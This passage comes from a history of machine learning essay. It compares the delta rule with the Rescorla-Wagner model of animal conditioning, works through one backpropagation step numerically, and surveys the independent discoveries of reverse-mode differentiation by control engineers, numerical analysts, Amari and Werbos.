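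| Learning rate c | Salience times learning rate, αᵢβ |

With these substitutions, the formulas are identical if all cues are equally salient and β is the same whether or not the outcome occurs.

Adaline used a different coding, in which switches sent −1 when off, so the weight of an absent input also changed, in the opposite direction from the weights of the inputs that were present. An animal that learned this way would associate a tone less strongly with shock after seeing a light followed by a shock without the tone. In 1994 the psychologists Linda Van Hamme and Edward Wasserman proposed revising the Rescorla-Wagner model to change absent cues in this way, because people judging causes seemed to reason like that. Adaline also had a fixed input, whose counterpart in the Rescorla-Wagner model is the experimental chamber, treated as a cue that is always present. The fixed input meant that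 either coding could express the same relations between input and output, but training could leave a particular cue with a different weight.

Differences in salience matter less than they appear to, because the delta rule can represent a more salient cue, such as a brighter light, as a larger input. A cue's contribution to the output is its weight times its input. If the input is √α, that contribution grows exactly as the strength of a cue with salience α grows in the Rescorla-Wagner model.

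Unequal values of β change the strength that the model learns. Suppose a shock follows half the presentations of a light. Under the delta rule, the strength settles around 0.5, which minimizes the squared error. If β is twice as large on trials with the shock, the strength settles around 0.67, and the animal overestimates the danger. Rescorla and Wagner generally assumed that β was larger on such trials, though Gluck and Bower (1988), in *From Conditioning to Category Learning*, note that most of the model's predictions do not depend on this assumption. Dawson (2008) compared the model with the perceptron, an early neural network that learns by a closely related rule, and found that although the two are formally equivalent, they can predict different results in some conditioning experiments. He attributed this to differences in the algorithms.

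The delta rule and the Rescorla-Wagner model therefore match much more closely than most of the inventions on lists of multiple discoveries. The match covers a whole formula, and the remaining differences can be explained and measured.

### Who knew of whom

Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, at the University of Massachusetts, were studying networks of goal-seeking components. In a 1981 report for the US Air Force, they called the identity of the two formulas "a fact that is not generally realized." They made the same point that year in *Psychological Review*. The engineers' report had appeared twenty-one years earlier, and the psychologists' chapter nine years earlier.

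Barto and Sutton found the match striking, because Widrow and Hoff had wanted an algorithm for solving linear equations while Rescorla and Wagner had wanted a compact description of many experiments. They called it "fortuitous" that the psychologists' theory also turned out to be an important algorithm. Six years later, in *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning*, Sutton and Barto (1987) said instead that the correspondence should not be surprising, given how similar the demands were in the two cases. The second reaction seems closer to the truth. An animal and an adaptive machine both receive several signals at once, have to anticipate an outcome, and can correct themselves only a little at a time. If the signals' predictions are added together and corrections are proportional to the error, the delta rule is nearly the only rule possible. Bush and Mosteller had already made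 corrections proportional to an error, and Kamin's experiments with rats suggested that signals presented together should share a single error.

Milin, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues (2020) write in *Keeping it simple* that Rescorla and Wagner rediscovered the engineers' Adaline rule accidentally, but offer no testimony from either man. Indirect evidence also suggests that the two psychologists did not know about Adaline. Their steps are easy to trace within psychology, from the older learning equations to Kamin's results, without anything from engineering. They also made no use of the proof that the weights approach the least squared error, which was the most attractive part of the engineers' theory and which someone borrowing the rule would have had good reason to mention. They could still have heard about the rule in a conversation or a half-remembered lecture.

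Influence in the other direction, from psychology to engineering, is easier to see but less specific. Widrow and Hoff described their unit as a neuron, after a model by the mathematician John von Neumann, and wrote of teaching it and of its experience. They also knew of Frank Rosenblatt's work on machines that classify patterns. The general idea that a device could learn like an animal was therefore widely known by 1960, even if the formula was not.

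Albert Uttley may also have discovered the rule independently. In the 1970s he proposed an artificial neuron called the informon, which he had arrived at through information theory. He wanted each connection to reflect how much information an input gives about the output. Barto and Sutton showed that his rule, without its complications, is essentially the delta rule, and they regarded it as an independent discovery of the rule's advantages. Uttley had noticed the resemblance to the Rescorla-Wagner model by 1975. However, his version treats the shock or food as an inhibitory input, which has the awkward implication that food suppresses the response it normally causes.

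Milin and colleagues also count the computer scientist Teuvo Kohonen as a rediscoverer in 1972, but this is doubtful. His paper that year was about memories that store correlations between patterns, as the simpler Hebbian rule does. The Hebbian rule strengthens a connection whenever the units at both ends are active together, and it has no error term.

### How well the model fits animals

The delta rule was designed to train machines, whereas the Rescorla-Wagner model was designed to describe how animals learn. Adaline followed the delta rule because it was built to do so. Whether a rat's brain does anything similar is an empirical question. The match between the two formulas shows that evolution also produced the rule, but only to the extent that the Rescorla-Wagner model describes animals accurately.

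Besides blocking, the model accounts for overshadowing, in which a bright light and a faint tone appear together from the start and the animal learns mostly about the light. It also accounts for conditioned inhibition, in which a light predicts a shock except when a tone accompanies it. The light's strength rises to 1, so the tone's strength must fall to −1 for the total to be 0 when they appear together, and the tone becomes a safety signal. The model also explains Rescorla's finding about correlation. If shocks also occur when the tone is off, the chamber becomes a predictor of shock and partly blocks learning about the tone.

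Gluck and Bower had students diagnose 250 imaginary patients, each with some combination of four symptoms and one of two invented diseases, and told them the correct diagnosis each time. One disease was much rarer, but patients with a certain symptom were equally likely to have either. The students diagnosed the rare disease more often in these patients, and a network trained by the delta rule makes the same mistake. The symptom stands out as a predictor of the rare disease, whereas other symptoms compete with it as predictors of the common one.

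The Rescorla-Wagner model also has well-documented failures. It predicts that a safety signal with a strength of −1 will lose its power if it appears repeatedly on its own with no shock, because the total prediction is −1, the outcome is 0, and the difference pushes the strength back toward 0. This does not happen in animals. The model also cannot explain why animals are very slow to learn that a cue signals food if the cue previously occurred at random with respect to food. Because it works trial by trial, it cannot represent the interval between cue and outcome, which strongly affects learning. Sutton and Barto tried to fix this with a later model that updates its predictions from moment to moment.

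The most serious problem, according to Dayan and Long, is an effect called downwards unblocking. An animal first learns that a light leads to two rewards, several seconds apart. The experimenter then adds a tone and leaves out the second reward. The light predicts more reward than the animal gets, so the gap is negative and the tone should become a sign that reward is missing. This happened when the two rewards had been close together, but when they had been far apart, the animals treated the tone as a sign that reward was coming. The result is a problem for the assumption that predictions add up, which is the part of the model that makes it the delta rule for several inputs.

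Other psychologists kept a separate gap for each cue and explained blocking differently. Pearce and Hall (1980) distinguish two kinds of model. In the first, which includes the Rescorla-Wagner model, an outcome that the animal already expects no longer produces learning. In the second, a cue that provides no new information becomes ineffective, so animals stop learning about the tone. Both kinds predict blocking, so Kamin's result is weaker evidence for the delta rule than its fame suggests.

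Blocking has proved less dependable than textbook authors imply. In 2016 Elisa Maes and colleagues reported 15 experiments that failed to produce it, despite using procedures very similar or identical to published ones. They suspected that journals had published the successes and not the failures. Fabian Soto replied in 2018 that modern theories of conditioning predict such failures under some conditions, such as when an animal treats two similar cues as a single pattern. Soto's explanation keeps the general idea of learning from error but requires a more complicated theory than the 1972 equation, which in its basic form treats the light and the tone as separate additive parts.

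The Rescorla-Wagner model also cannot explain how animals learn that a light alone and a tone alone each bring food but that the two together bring none. No set of separate strengths for the light and the tone can produce this, for the same reason that a network without hidden units cannot tell whether two inputs match. Psychologists can fix the problem by supposing that the combination acts as an additional cue, much as engineers add a hidden unit, but the delta rule does not supply that cue. Widrow found no way to train two layers in the 1960s, and engineers later turned to the generalized delta rule that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published in 1986.

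The Rescorla-Wagner model has survived partly because its rivals also have problems. In *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner Model*, Miller, Barnet and Grahame (1995) found that the newer models were highly complex, had at least as many failures of their own, or both. They concluded that the Rescorla-Wagner model had helped the field by stimulating research, but that nobody should regard it as inherently correct or judge other models by whether they agree with it. They noted that researchers had begun to do this with neural networks, treating equivalence to the model as a benchmark, often after building in the delta rule. Such a test is close to circular when the rule is already built in. In 2020 Milin and colleagues still described the rule as one of a few biologically plausible principles of learning, and used it to study language.

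### What the match is evidence of

Rescorla and Wagner had an advantage over Widrow and Hoff because they were studying animals that already learned, so they did not have to invent a procedure that works. Kamin's experiments on rats had in effect shown them that cues presented together share a single prediction error. If their model is right, natural selection had produced the delta rule independently. Their success is therefore good evidence that the rule is easy to recognize, but weaker evidence that it is easy to find from nothing.

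Even a perfect fit to behavior would leave some doubt about whether animals use the delta rule. Gluck and Bower point out that the rule's weights eventually reach the coefficients of an ordinary linear regression, so a system that calculated regressions in a different way would show many of the same effects after enough training. Dayan and Long derive the rule by assuming that each cue adds its own amount to the expected reward and that the remaining variation in reward is random noise. An animal that evolved to predict well in a world roughly like that would look as if it used the delta rule. The safest conclusion is that evolution produced animals that compare outcomes with predictions, and that often combine several cues to make those predictions.

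The match between the delta rule and the Rescorla-Wagner model also doesn't show that evolution could easily produce this kind of learning. Rats, pigeons and people inherited their nervous systems from a common ancestor, so the pattern found in all three may have evolved only once. However unlikely that was, we would still see one success, because otherwise we would not be here to ask the question.

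The case is stronger evidence about engineers and scientists, because the argument that multiple discoverers share their advantages applies less here than usual. Rescorla and Wagner did not need calculus to write down their equation, and neither group needed a digital computer, since one can work out the model's predictions with a pencil and Adaline's first operator adjusted the weights by hand. They shared a habit of describing change as a fixed fraction of a gap, which is common enough in science to make the rule look easy. But the rule is for a single layer, where each weight's share of the error is obvious, so it is weak evidence about how hard people would find credit assignment with hidden units.

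The history of the delta rule also only partly supports the idea that the rule was never the hard part. Engineers were using it in high-speed modems by 1965 and to cancel noise on telephone lines soon after, so some uses required very little else. Other uses required faster computers. Milin and colleagues applied essentially the same formula to almost 11 million examples from a collection of texts, adjusting about 1.8 billion weights, which took their server about 30 hours. But a single Adaline could not tell whether two inputs match, no matter how much computing power was available.

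Letters, drafts or reading lists from Yale between 1968 and 1972 could settle whether Rescorla and Wagner worked independently. To answer the question about evolution, researchers would have to show that connections in the brain from different cues change in response to one shared error, and then find the same arrangement in animals whose last common ancestor did not have it. The activity of dopamine cells in vertebrates fits a prediction error, but vertebrates are a single lineage, so this evidence can't show that the arrangement evolved more than once.

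## Backpropagation and its discoveries outside neural network research

The delta rule works for a single layer of adjustable weights, and backpropagation extends it to networks with hidden units. Before anyone trained a network with backpropagation, several people had worked out its central idea while planning flights, modeling chemical processes or estimating rounding errors. Whether they discovered backpropagation depends on what counts as the same discovery, which is easier to judge after working through the algorithm once with numbers.

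### One step of backpropagation

An example network has one input, one hidden unit and one output. The input x is 2 and the correct output is 1. The weight from the input to the hidden unit is w = 0.5, and the weight from the hidden unit to the output is v = 0.8. The hidden unit multiplies its input by w, adds a constant of −1, and passes the total, a, through the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

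The forward pass runs the network and keeps the intermediate results:

1. The hidden unit's total is a = wx − 1 = 0.
2. Its output is h = 1/(1 + e⁰) = 0.5.
3. The network's output is y = vh = 0.4.
4. Half the squared error is E = ½(1 − 0.4)² = 0.18.

The backward pass starts at the output and calculates how fast E changes as each quantity rises:

1. For y, the rate is −(1 − 0.4) = −0.6.
2. For v, it is −0.6 × h = −0.3, because y changes with v in proportion to h.
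3. For h, it is −0.6 × v = −0.48.
4. For a, it is −0.48 × 0.25 = −0.12, because the slope of the curve is h(1 − h), which is 0.25 here.
5. For w, it is −0.12 × x = −0.24.

Gradient descent then moves each weight in the opposite direction to its rate. With a learning rate of 0.5, v rises by 0.15 to 0.95, and w rises by 0.12 to 0.62. When the network runs again, its output is 0.53 instead of 0.4, and E has fallen from 0.18 to 0.11. Raising w alone from 0.5 to 0.51 lowers E by about 0.0024, or 0.24 times the change in w, which confirms the rate for w.

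The correction to v is the delta rule with h as the input. The correction to w is the new part, and it depends on the slope of the hidden unit's curve. For a threshold unit, that slope is zero almost everywhere, so the correction is too.

The backward pass calculates each rate from one it has already calculated. If the hidden unit had a thousand inputs, the backward pass would calculate −0.12 once and multiply it by each input. If the hidden unit fed several later units, the backward pass would add up the contributions from each of them.

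This reuse separates backpropagation from the chain rule of calculus, which Leibniz was using in 1676. Under the chain rule, an early quantity's effect along one route through a network is the product of the rates of change along that route, and its total effect is the sum over all routes. Suppose an input reaches an output through ten hidden layers of ten units, with each unit connected to every unit in the next layer. This network has ten billion routes but only 920 connections. The mathematician Griewank (2012) notes in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* that the work of adding up routes typically grows exponentially with the depth of the calculation. The backward pass gets the same answer by crossing each connection once.

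### What a gradient costs

Nudging N weights one at a time takes N + 1 runs of the network, including one with the weights unchanged. If the network has a million weights and each run takes a thousandth of a second, one small improvement takes about 17 minutes. Backpropagation takes a few thousandths of a second, because the backward pass takes a small multiple of the time of one run, regardless of the number of weights.

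The forward pass in the example multiplied v by h. The backward pass then multiplied −0.6 by h to get the rate for v, and −0.6 by v to get the rate for h. So each multiplication in the forward pass leads to two more in the backward pass, making three in all. Griewank gives three as the exact ratio for calculations built only from additions, subtractions and multiplications.

The ratio can be lower in practice, because a function and its derivatives often share the parts that take the most computation. Calculating h required an exponential, for instance, but calculating the slope of the curve required only h. In 1982 the optimization researcher Philip Wolfe wrote that the ratio was usually 1.5, and that it was "a common misconception" to expect n + 1 for a function of n variables.

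In *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) timed nudging and the backward method on a formula for the energy of a mixed fluid. With eight variables, nudging took 7 times as long as evaluating the formula once, and with fifty, 29 times as long. The backward method took about twice as long as one evaluation in both cases. With a single variable, nudging was faster.

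The method has two limitations. It is efficient only when a calculation ends in one number of interest, because each additional result generally requires its own backward pass. Training a network meets this condition, since the error is a single number. The backward pass also uses the intermediate results of the forward pass in reverse order, so the computer has to store them or calculate them again. This was a serious problem when computers had little memory.

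Reverse-mode differentiation applies to any calculation built from differentiable steps. Backpropagation is the special case in which the calculation is a neural network followed by a measure of its error. Baydin and colleagues illustrate the general method with the formula ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂), with x₁ at 2 and x₂ at 5. The variable x₂ affects the result through the product, at a rate of 2, and through the sine, at a rate of about −0.28. The backward pass adds these rates to get the derivative with respect to x₂, about 1.72, and also gives the derivative with respect to x₁, which is 5.5.

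### What counts as the same discovery

The 1986 paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, which made backpropagation famous, combined five things:

- **The chain rule**, which gives the effect of an early quantity on a later one.
- **A backward recursion**, which starts from the final result and reuses each rate to calculate the ones before it.
- **Adjustment of parameters**, which means using the rates to improve something step by step.
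- **A multilayer network** as the thing to improve.
- **A demonstration** that the hidden units learn something useful.

Treating the chain rule as enough to count as discovering backpropagation would credit Leibniz with the discovery. Requiring a demonstration of the rule would exclude almost everyone before the 1980s, leaving little repetition to explain. Neither standard helps much in judging how hard the rule was to find.

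The backward recursion is the best test of whether two people found the same method, because it makes the gradient efficient to compute and does not follow automatically from knowing the chain rule. Adjusting parameters matters too, since the recursion alone calculates derivatives but is not a learning rule. The demonstration, by contrast, is an experimental result about how well gradient descent works, and someone could have had the complete formula without it.

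If discovering backpropagation requires applying it to a multilayer network, no one outside neural network research can qualify, because anyone who applied it that way would count as a neural network researcher. That chemists and circuit designers did not do so reflects their interests more than the difficulty of the rule.

### Flight paths and the adjoint method

In 1952, while Hughes engineers were testing an air-to-air missile over a desert range, the range-safety officer asked how far it could glide if the guidance failed after the motor burned out. Arthur Bryson, who then worked at Hughes, later recalled that the standard solution for gliders would have made the missile climb steeply and loop. One of his colleagues restated the question in the calculus of variations, the mathematics of finding the best path or curve, but the best analog computers of the day could not solve it.

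Bryson later advised Raytheon, where engineers wanted to know how a missile should vary its thrust to fly as far as possible, and how an interceptor should climb to reach a given altitude in the least time. Digital computers made such problems manageable, but engineers also needed efficient algorithms. According to Bryson, his group and Henry Kelley independently developed gradient methods in 1960 and 1961. Kelley published his in 1960. Bryson published in 1961 and again, with Walter Denham of Raytheon, in 1962.

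Both methods start with an imperfect flight plan and improve it a little at a time. Suppose a simulated flight lasts 300 seconds and the plan sets the angle of the nose once per second. Finding the effect of each setting by changing it slightly would take 301 simulated flights, one with the original plan and one for each changed setting. The adjoint method takes one simulated flight and one calculation that runs backward from the end to find how much a small change in the missile's height or speed at each moment would change the final result.

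Suppose an extra meter of height at second 200 would add 8 meters to the range, and raising the nose by one degree at second 199 would add half a meter of height by second 200. That extra height would add 4 meters to the range. A full calculation would also subtract the range lost through reduced speed. The effects of height and speed at second 199 on the range can be calculated from their effects at second 200, without simulating the rest of the flight again. In *A Steepest-Ascent Method for Solving Optimum Programming Problems*, Bryson and Denham (1962) describe this as integrating the adjoint equations, which govern these effects, for small disturbances around a "nominal" path.

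Mizutani and Dreyfus, in *Stagewise Newton, differential dynamic programming, and neighboring optimum control for neural-network learning*, write the method for a process with separate stages and apply it to a multilayer network. With one state variable and a cost that depends only on the final state, it has three steps:

1. At the last stage, the adjoint variable λ is the rate at which the final cost changes with the final state.
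2. At each earlier stage, λ equals the next stage's λ times the rate at which the next state changes with the current one.
3. The gradient for each control setting is the next stage's λ times the rate at which the next state changes with that setting.

With several state variables, one adds up the contributions from each. The terms correspond as follows, with values from the worked example.

| Control theory | Multilayer network | Example |
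|---|---|---|
| State at a stage | Outputs of the units in a layer | h = 0.5, y = 0.4 |
| Control settings | Weights | w = 0.5, v = 0.8 |
| Adjoint variables | Rates at which the error changes with those outputs | −0.48 for h, −0.6 for y |
| Final cost | Measure of error | E = 0.18 |

The adjoint method for separate stages and backpropagation for a layered network are therefore the same calculation. Mizutani, Dreyfus and Nishio (2000), in *On derivation of MLP backpropagation from the Kelley-Bryson optimal-control gradient formula*, call backpropagation a simplified version of the control formula. Control problems can include penalties at each stage, such as for heating during a flight, and the general formula has terms for them. The error of an ordinary network depends only on its final output, so those terms disappear.

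A flight plan is for a single flight from a known starting point, whereas a network must use the same weights for many examples. Dreyfus (1990), in *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure*, handled this difference by combining all the training examples into one large network with an output for each example, which turns training into a standard control problem. This is a small step for someone who already thinks of a network as a process to control.

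Lev Pontryagin's work in the Soviet Union makes it harder to say who came first. His maximum principle, from the late 1950s, uses the same adjoint variables, and Griewank and Baydin et al. both describe reverse-mode differentiation as its discrete-time counterpart. But the principle is a condition that the best path must satisfy, while Kelley and Bryson used adjoint variables to improve a path that did not yet satisfy it, which is much closer to what a learning rule does.

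In 1962 Stuart Dreyfus derived the gradient formulas from the chain rule alone, without the calculus of variations, and neural network researchers later used the same derivation. In 1990 he credited the formulas themselves to Kelley and Bryson and claimed only the simpler derivation, so his work was not a separate discovery of the formulas.

If Bryson's recollection is right, he and Kelley discovered the method independently. But their two discoveries are little better evidence than one of how hard the method was to find, because both men were solving the same kind of problem in the same years with the same mathematics. Bryson (1996), in *Optimal control*, traces that mathematics back to the seventeenth century and calls the digital computer, which came on the market in the 1950s, the "truly enabling element" for using the theory. Merton would have expected two people to succeed at about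 the same time in those circumstances.

### Chemical processes, circuits and rounding errors

Griewank credits G. M. Ostrovskii with discovering the backward method around 1965 and using it on models of chemical processes. Ostrovskii and two colleagues published it in 1971. They also suggested saving memory by storing only some intermediate results and recalculating the others. Griewank does not say whether they used the derivatives to adjust a process or only to study it.

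Also in 1971, Gary Hachtel and colleagues published work on optimizing electronic circuits, which are the "network" in their paper's phrase "network design." They computed gradients backward for circuits whose behavior changes over time, starting from the adjoint equation, also called the costate equation. They may have been the first to show how the continuous-time equations relate to a backward pass through a computer's separate steps. Because they began with the adjoint equation, their work is better described as an extension of control theory than as another independent discovery.

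In 1967 Seppo Linnainmaa enrolled in the first computer science class at the University of Helsinki. He studied some optimization there, but it did not particularly interest him, and he worked on rounding error instead. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so every step of a long calculation can introduce a small error. Linnainmaa wanted to know how much these errors together could affect the answer.

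The effect of rounding depends on how sensitive the answer is to a small disturbance at each step. If the computer in the worked example had stored h as 0.501 instead of 0.5, the result E would have changed by about −0.48 × 0.001. The total effect of rounding is roughly the sum of such terms over all the steps. A calculation with a million steps has a million possible disturbances and one answer, just as a network can have a million weights and one error. Linnainmaa therefore needed the same rates that the backward pass produces, although he was not trying to adjust any of the numbers.

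Griewank reports that Linnainmaa thought of the method in a Copenhagen park in 1970. That year Linnainmaa completed a master's thesis in Finnish, and in 1976 he published some of his results in English. The thesis contains an explicit backward recursion for calculations of any structure, including those in which a result is used again only several steps later. The recursion was therefore more general than the stage-by-stage control methods of the early 1960s. But Linnainmaa did not present it as an efficient way to compute gradients, and he did not use it to adjust parameters.

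### Compilers, lower bounds and a challenge

Bernt Speelpenning, a doctoral student at the University of Illinois, reached the method through compilers, which translate human-written code into machine instructions. His adviser, Bill Gear, asked him to automatically generate efficient code for the derivatives used in simulating systems that combine very fast and very slow changes. These simulations need the effect of every variable on every rate of change. The backward method has no general advantage when so many results are needed, but Speelpenning found it anyway. A good compiler avoids calculating the same quantity twice, and the backward pass saves work in much the same way.

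Speelpenning completed his thesis in January 1980. Baydin and colleagues credit him with the first truly automatic version, in which a person supplies an ordinary program and the computer produces the derivative calculation. Linnainmaa had described the recursion, but Speelpenning removed the need to apply it by hand to each new problem.

Baur and Strassen (1983) studied the minimum number of operations that certain calculations require. In *The Complexity of Partial Derivatives*, they proved that calculating a function together with all its partial derivatives takes at most three times as many operations as calculating the function alone, counting multiplications and divisions but not additions or multiplications by constants. The journal received their paper in January 1982.

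Baur and Strassen used this result to show that certain functions take many operations to calculate. The sum x₁³ + x₂³ + … + xₙ³ has the derivatives 3x₁², 3x₂² and so on. If calculating all these derivatives together requires at least some number of operations, calculating the sum must require at least a third as many, because otherwise the backward method would produce the derivatives in fewer operations than that minimum. The same reasoning shows that a fast way to calculate the determinant of a matrix, or table of numbers, would also give a fast way to invert the matrix, because the determinant's derivatives contain what one needs to invert it.

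In the summer of 1987, Griewank had just arrived at Argonne National Laboratory when his colleague Jorge Moré challenged him to find a function whose gradient takes much more computation than the function itself. While working on the problem, Griewank rediscovered backpropagation, which makes such a function impossible to find. Moré's challenge helped him considerably, since it amounted to a guess that a gradient never takes much more computation than its function.

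### How many discoveries there were

Researchers sometimes have an idea several years before publishing it. The earlier date usually depends on someone's memory, and using it can change who came first. Ostrovskii comes before Linnainmaa by the recalled dates, but after him if Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis counts as publication.

| Discoverer | Problem | Recalled date of idea | Publication | Used to adjust parameters |
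|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley | Flight paths | About 1960 | 1960 | Yes |
| Bryson | Flight paths | 1960–1961 | 1961, 1962 | Yes |
| Dreyfus | Optimal control | None separate | 1962 | Yes |
| Ostrovskii and colleagues | Chemical processes | About 1965 | 1971 | Unclear |
| Hachtel and colleagues | Circuit design | 1960s | 1971 | Yes |
| Linnainmaa | Rounding error | 1970 | 1970 (thesis), 1976 (English) | No |
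| Speelpenning | Automatic derivative code | None separate | 1980 (thesis) | No |
| Baur and Strassen | Minimum cost of calculations | By January 1982 | 1983 | No |
| Griewank | Cost of gradients in optimization | 1987 | 1989 | Intended for it |

Everyone in the table had the chain rule and a backward recursion, but nobody had trained a multilayer network or shown that hidden units could learn, so by the strictest standard nobody outside neural network research discovered backpropagation. If the backward recursion is enough, people outside the field found it perhaps six times: once in control theory, and once each by Ostrovskii's group, Linnainmaa, Speelpenning, Baur and Strassen, and Griewank. Six could be too high, because Linnainmaa's English paper was available from 1976 and a later discoverer might have heard of the idea without remembering where. If adjusting parameters is also required,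 the control engineers clearly qualify, Griewank had the same purpose in mind, and it is unclear whether Ostrovskii's group does.

The discoverers had different purposes, which supports the view that the rule is easy to find. Linnainmaa was not trying to improve anything, and Baur and Strassen wanted to prove that calculations required many operations. But all of them treated a calculation, or a flight, as a sequence of simple steps whose effects could be followed one at a time, a way of thinking that computer programming had made common by the 1960s.

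There is also some evidence that the recursion was less obvious than the list of successes makes it seem. In 1964 R. E. Wengert published a general method for calculating derivatives as a program runs, but his method ran forward. In the worked example, it would start from w and find that raising w changes a at a rate of 2, h at a rate of 0.5, y at a rate of 0.4, and E at a rate of −0.24. The rate for E is correct, but the method needs a separate pass for each weight, including v, so a network with a million weights would need a million passes.

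Wengert had the chain rule, a computer, and the idea of treating a program as a list of simple steps, and needed only to go through the list in reverse. Griewank and Andrea Walther, in a textbook that Baydin and colleagues cite, suggest that the backward method seems mysterious partly because people learn the chain rule as a procedure that runs forward. Wolfe's complaint in 1982 implies that many people who worked with gradients still believed they had to take a lot of computation. For every person in the table, there were probably many others who could have used the method but never looked for it because they did not know it was possible.

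News of the method spread slowly. Linnainmaa's work attracted little attention until Griewank telephoned him from Argonne in the late 1980s. Griewank rediscovered the method a year after Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published backpropagation in *Nature*, and more than 25 years after Kelley's paper on flight paths.

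## Discoveries of backpropagation inside neural network research

Neural network researchers reached backpropagation later than the control engineers, and with the more specific aim of training hidden units. Frank Rosenblatt wrote about "back-propagating" errors in 1962, but he used rules of thumb, not a gradient, to guess what each hidden threshold unit should have done. At least five people later arrived at the gradient or something close to it: Shun-ichi Amari, Paul Werbos, David Rumelhart, David Parker and Yann LeCun.

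### Amari's multilayer classifiers

In 1967 Amari, a mathematical engineer in Japan, proposed training all the layers of a network together by gradient descent, adjusting the weights slightly after each example. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, reports that Amari and his student Saito then trained a five-layer network, with two layers of adjustable weights, to separate classes that a single layer cannot.

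Saito's experiment used Amari's method to train a multilayer network by gradient descent almost twenty years before the *Nature* paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams. It is less clear whether Amari had the backward recursion, which calculates each derivative from ones already calculated. The network had so few adjustable layers that he could have worked out every derivative separately without too much computation. Schmidhuber credits him with gradient descent in multilayer networks, but credits backpropagation itself to Linnainmaa. In a 1993 interview, Rumelhart accepted that Amari had made the discovery but said that he "didn't do anything with it." This overlooks Saito's experiment, which had appeared in a book in Japanese.

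Two years before Amari's paper, Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, in Soviet Ukraine, had trained deep networks one layer at a time. They fitted each layer by regression, used separate data to remove units that did not help, and then added the next layer. By 1971 the method had produced a network with eight layers. It does not count as a discovery of backpropagation, because no error passes back from the output to the earlier layers, but it suggests that there was more than one workable way to train hidden units.

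### Werbos and psychic energy

Werbos says that he found backpropagation by putting Sigmund Freud's early theory of the mind into mathematics. A school friend from a medical family had told him about the theory, in which a kind of energy flows between neurons. The blogger Yuxi Liu reproduces Werbos's explanation in an essay on the history of backpropagation. If A causes B, a forward connection develops from A to B. If B then acquires an emotional charge, charge flows back to A in proportion to the charge on B and the strength of the connection.

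If "charge" means the rate at which the error changes, this is one step of the backward pass. In the worked example with one hidden unit, the rate for the hidden unit's output was the rate for the network's output times the weight between them, or −0.6 × 0.8 = −0.48. The next step multiplied this result by the slope of the hidden unit's curve. Freud's theory, as Werbos describes it, has no equivalent step, so the theory is complete only for units that only add their weighted inputs.

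In *Generalization of Backpropagation with Application to a Recurrent Gas Market Model*, Werbos (1988) writes that he published a "clumsy linear version" of backpropagation in 1968 and proposed a nonlinear one in documents he circulated in 1971 and 1972.

Werbos took the direction of the flow from Freud, but he had another reason to want derivatives. In the blog post *How Freud Gave Us Backpropagation and Links to Jung*, written as drpauljohn (2025), he recalls reading Donald Hebb's *The Organization of Behavior* during a summer job in 1964. He concluded that Hebb's learning rule could not do even as well as linear regression. He wrote this account decades later, and he has an interest in dating his work early. The earliest documents are the 1968 article and a 1972 thesis proposal, which he has since posted online.

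Members of the Harvard faculty doubted that the calculation was valid, so Werbos proved a theorem. He illustrates it with two equations in Werbos, in *Backpropagation Through Time*, published in 1990:

- z₂ = 4z₁
- z₃ = 3z₁ + 5z₂

Raising z₁ by 1 raises z₃ directly by 3. It also raises z₂ by 4, which raises z₃ by another 20, so the total effect is 23. Werbos called the total effect an ordered derivative. His theorem states that a quantity's total effect on the final result is its direct effect plus a sum over the intermediate quantities, where each term is the direct effect on an intermediate quantity times that intermediate quantity's total effect on the result. Working backward from the last quantity therefore gives every total in one pass. Like Linnainmaa's recursion, this works for calculations of any structure.

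Werbos's 1974 thesis applied the method mainly to a model for forecasting nationalism, developed by his adviser, the political scientist Karl Deutsch. He also built the method into a statistics package at MIT, whose manual appeared in 1975. In 1981 he gave a conference talk on uses of the method, including neural networks, and published it the next year. Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) describes the 1974 thesis as containing some preliminary discussion of networks, and the 1981 work as the first application specific to them. Werbos had the whole rule and had used it on real data by 1974, but he had not shown hidden units learning anything interesting.

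### A control theorist's doubts

In 1969 Yu-Chi Ho, who taught control theory at Harvard, and Arthur Bryson published *Applied Optimal Control*, a textbook that covers the adjoint method. Baydin and colleagues note that twenty years later the neural network researcher Robert Hecht-Nielsen cited the book and Werbos's thesis as the two earliest known instances of backpropagation.

Werbos says he took his algorithm to Ho in 1970 or 1971, as a method for recognizing patterns such as written characters. In a podcast interview, Mind Matters News' *Dr. Paul Werbos* (2021), he recalls Ho answering, "Not in a million years would this ever work."

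Werbos has given two different accounts of Ho's involvement. In the 1990s he told James Anderson and Edward Rosenfeld, who were collecting interviews for *Talking Nets*, that Ho had been on his committee. He was amused that people now credited backpropagation to Ho, who had said it wouldn't work. In 2021 he said that Ho was not on the thesis committee, although a close friend of Ho's was. The accounts may refer to different stages, since the earlier one begins with a paper Werbos wanted to write for a computer course. MDWiki's *Paul Werbos* lists Ho as an academic adviser, separately from Deutsch. In both accounts Ho heard the idea early and doubted it, but both come from Werbos.

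If the story is accurate, Ho may not have recognized his own field's method when it was applied to a network. Werbos wrote in 1990 that the faculty had a "legitimate concern" about such complicated derivative calculations, and he remembers Ho asking for theorems, which suggests that the doubts were about the mathematics. Alternatively, Ho may have understood the calculation but doubted that gradient descent would teach a network anything, as "not in a million years" suggests. That doubt would have been reasonable, because nobody had yet shown otherwise.

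In either case, knowing the adjoint method was not enough to make someone expect it to train networks. Going from flight paths to networks is a small step mathematically, but an expert apparently heard the idea in person and rejected it.

The Ho episode also weakens the case that Werbos worked independently of control theory. According to Liu, he had minored in decision and control for his master's degree in 1969, and Bryson had taught at Harvard until 1968. Werbos writes that his thesis cited work in control theory that also sent information backward, and that he could have derived his method by extending that work but found it easier to prove directly. He may well have reached the method through Freud and Hebb, as he says, but he did so after studying control theory, at a university where two leading experts on the adjoint method had taught.

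### Rumelhart's extension of the delta rule

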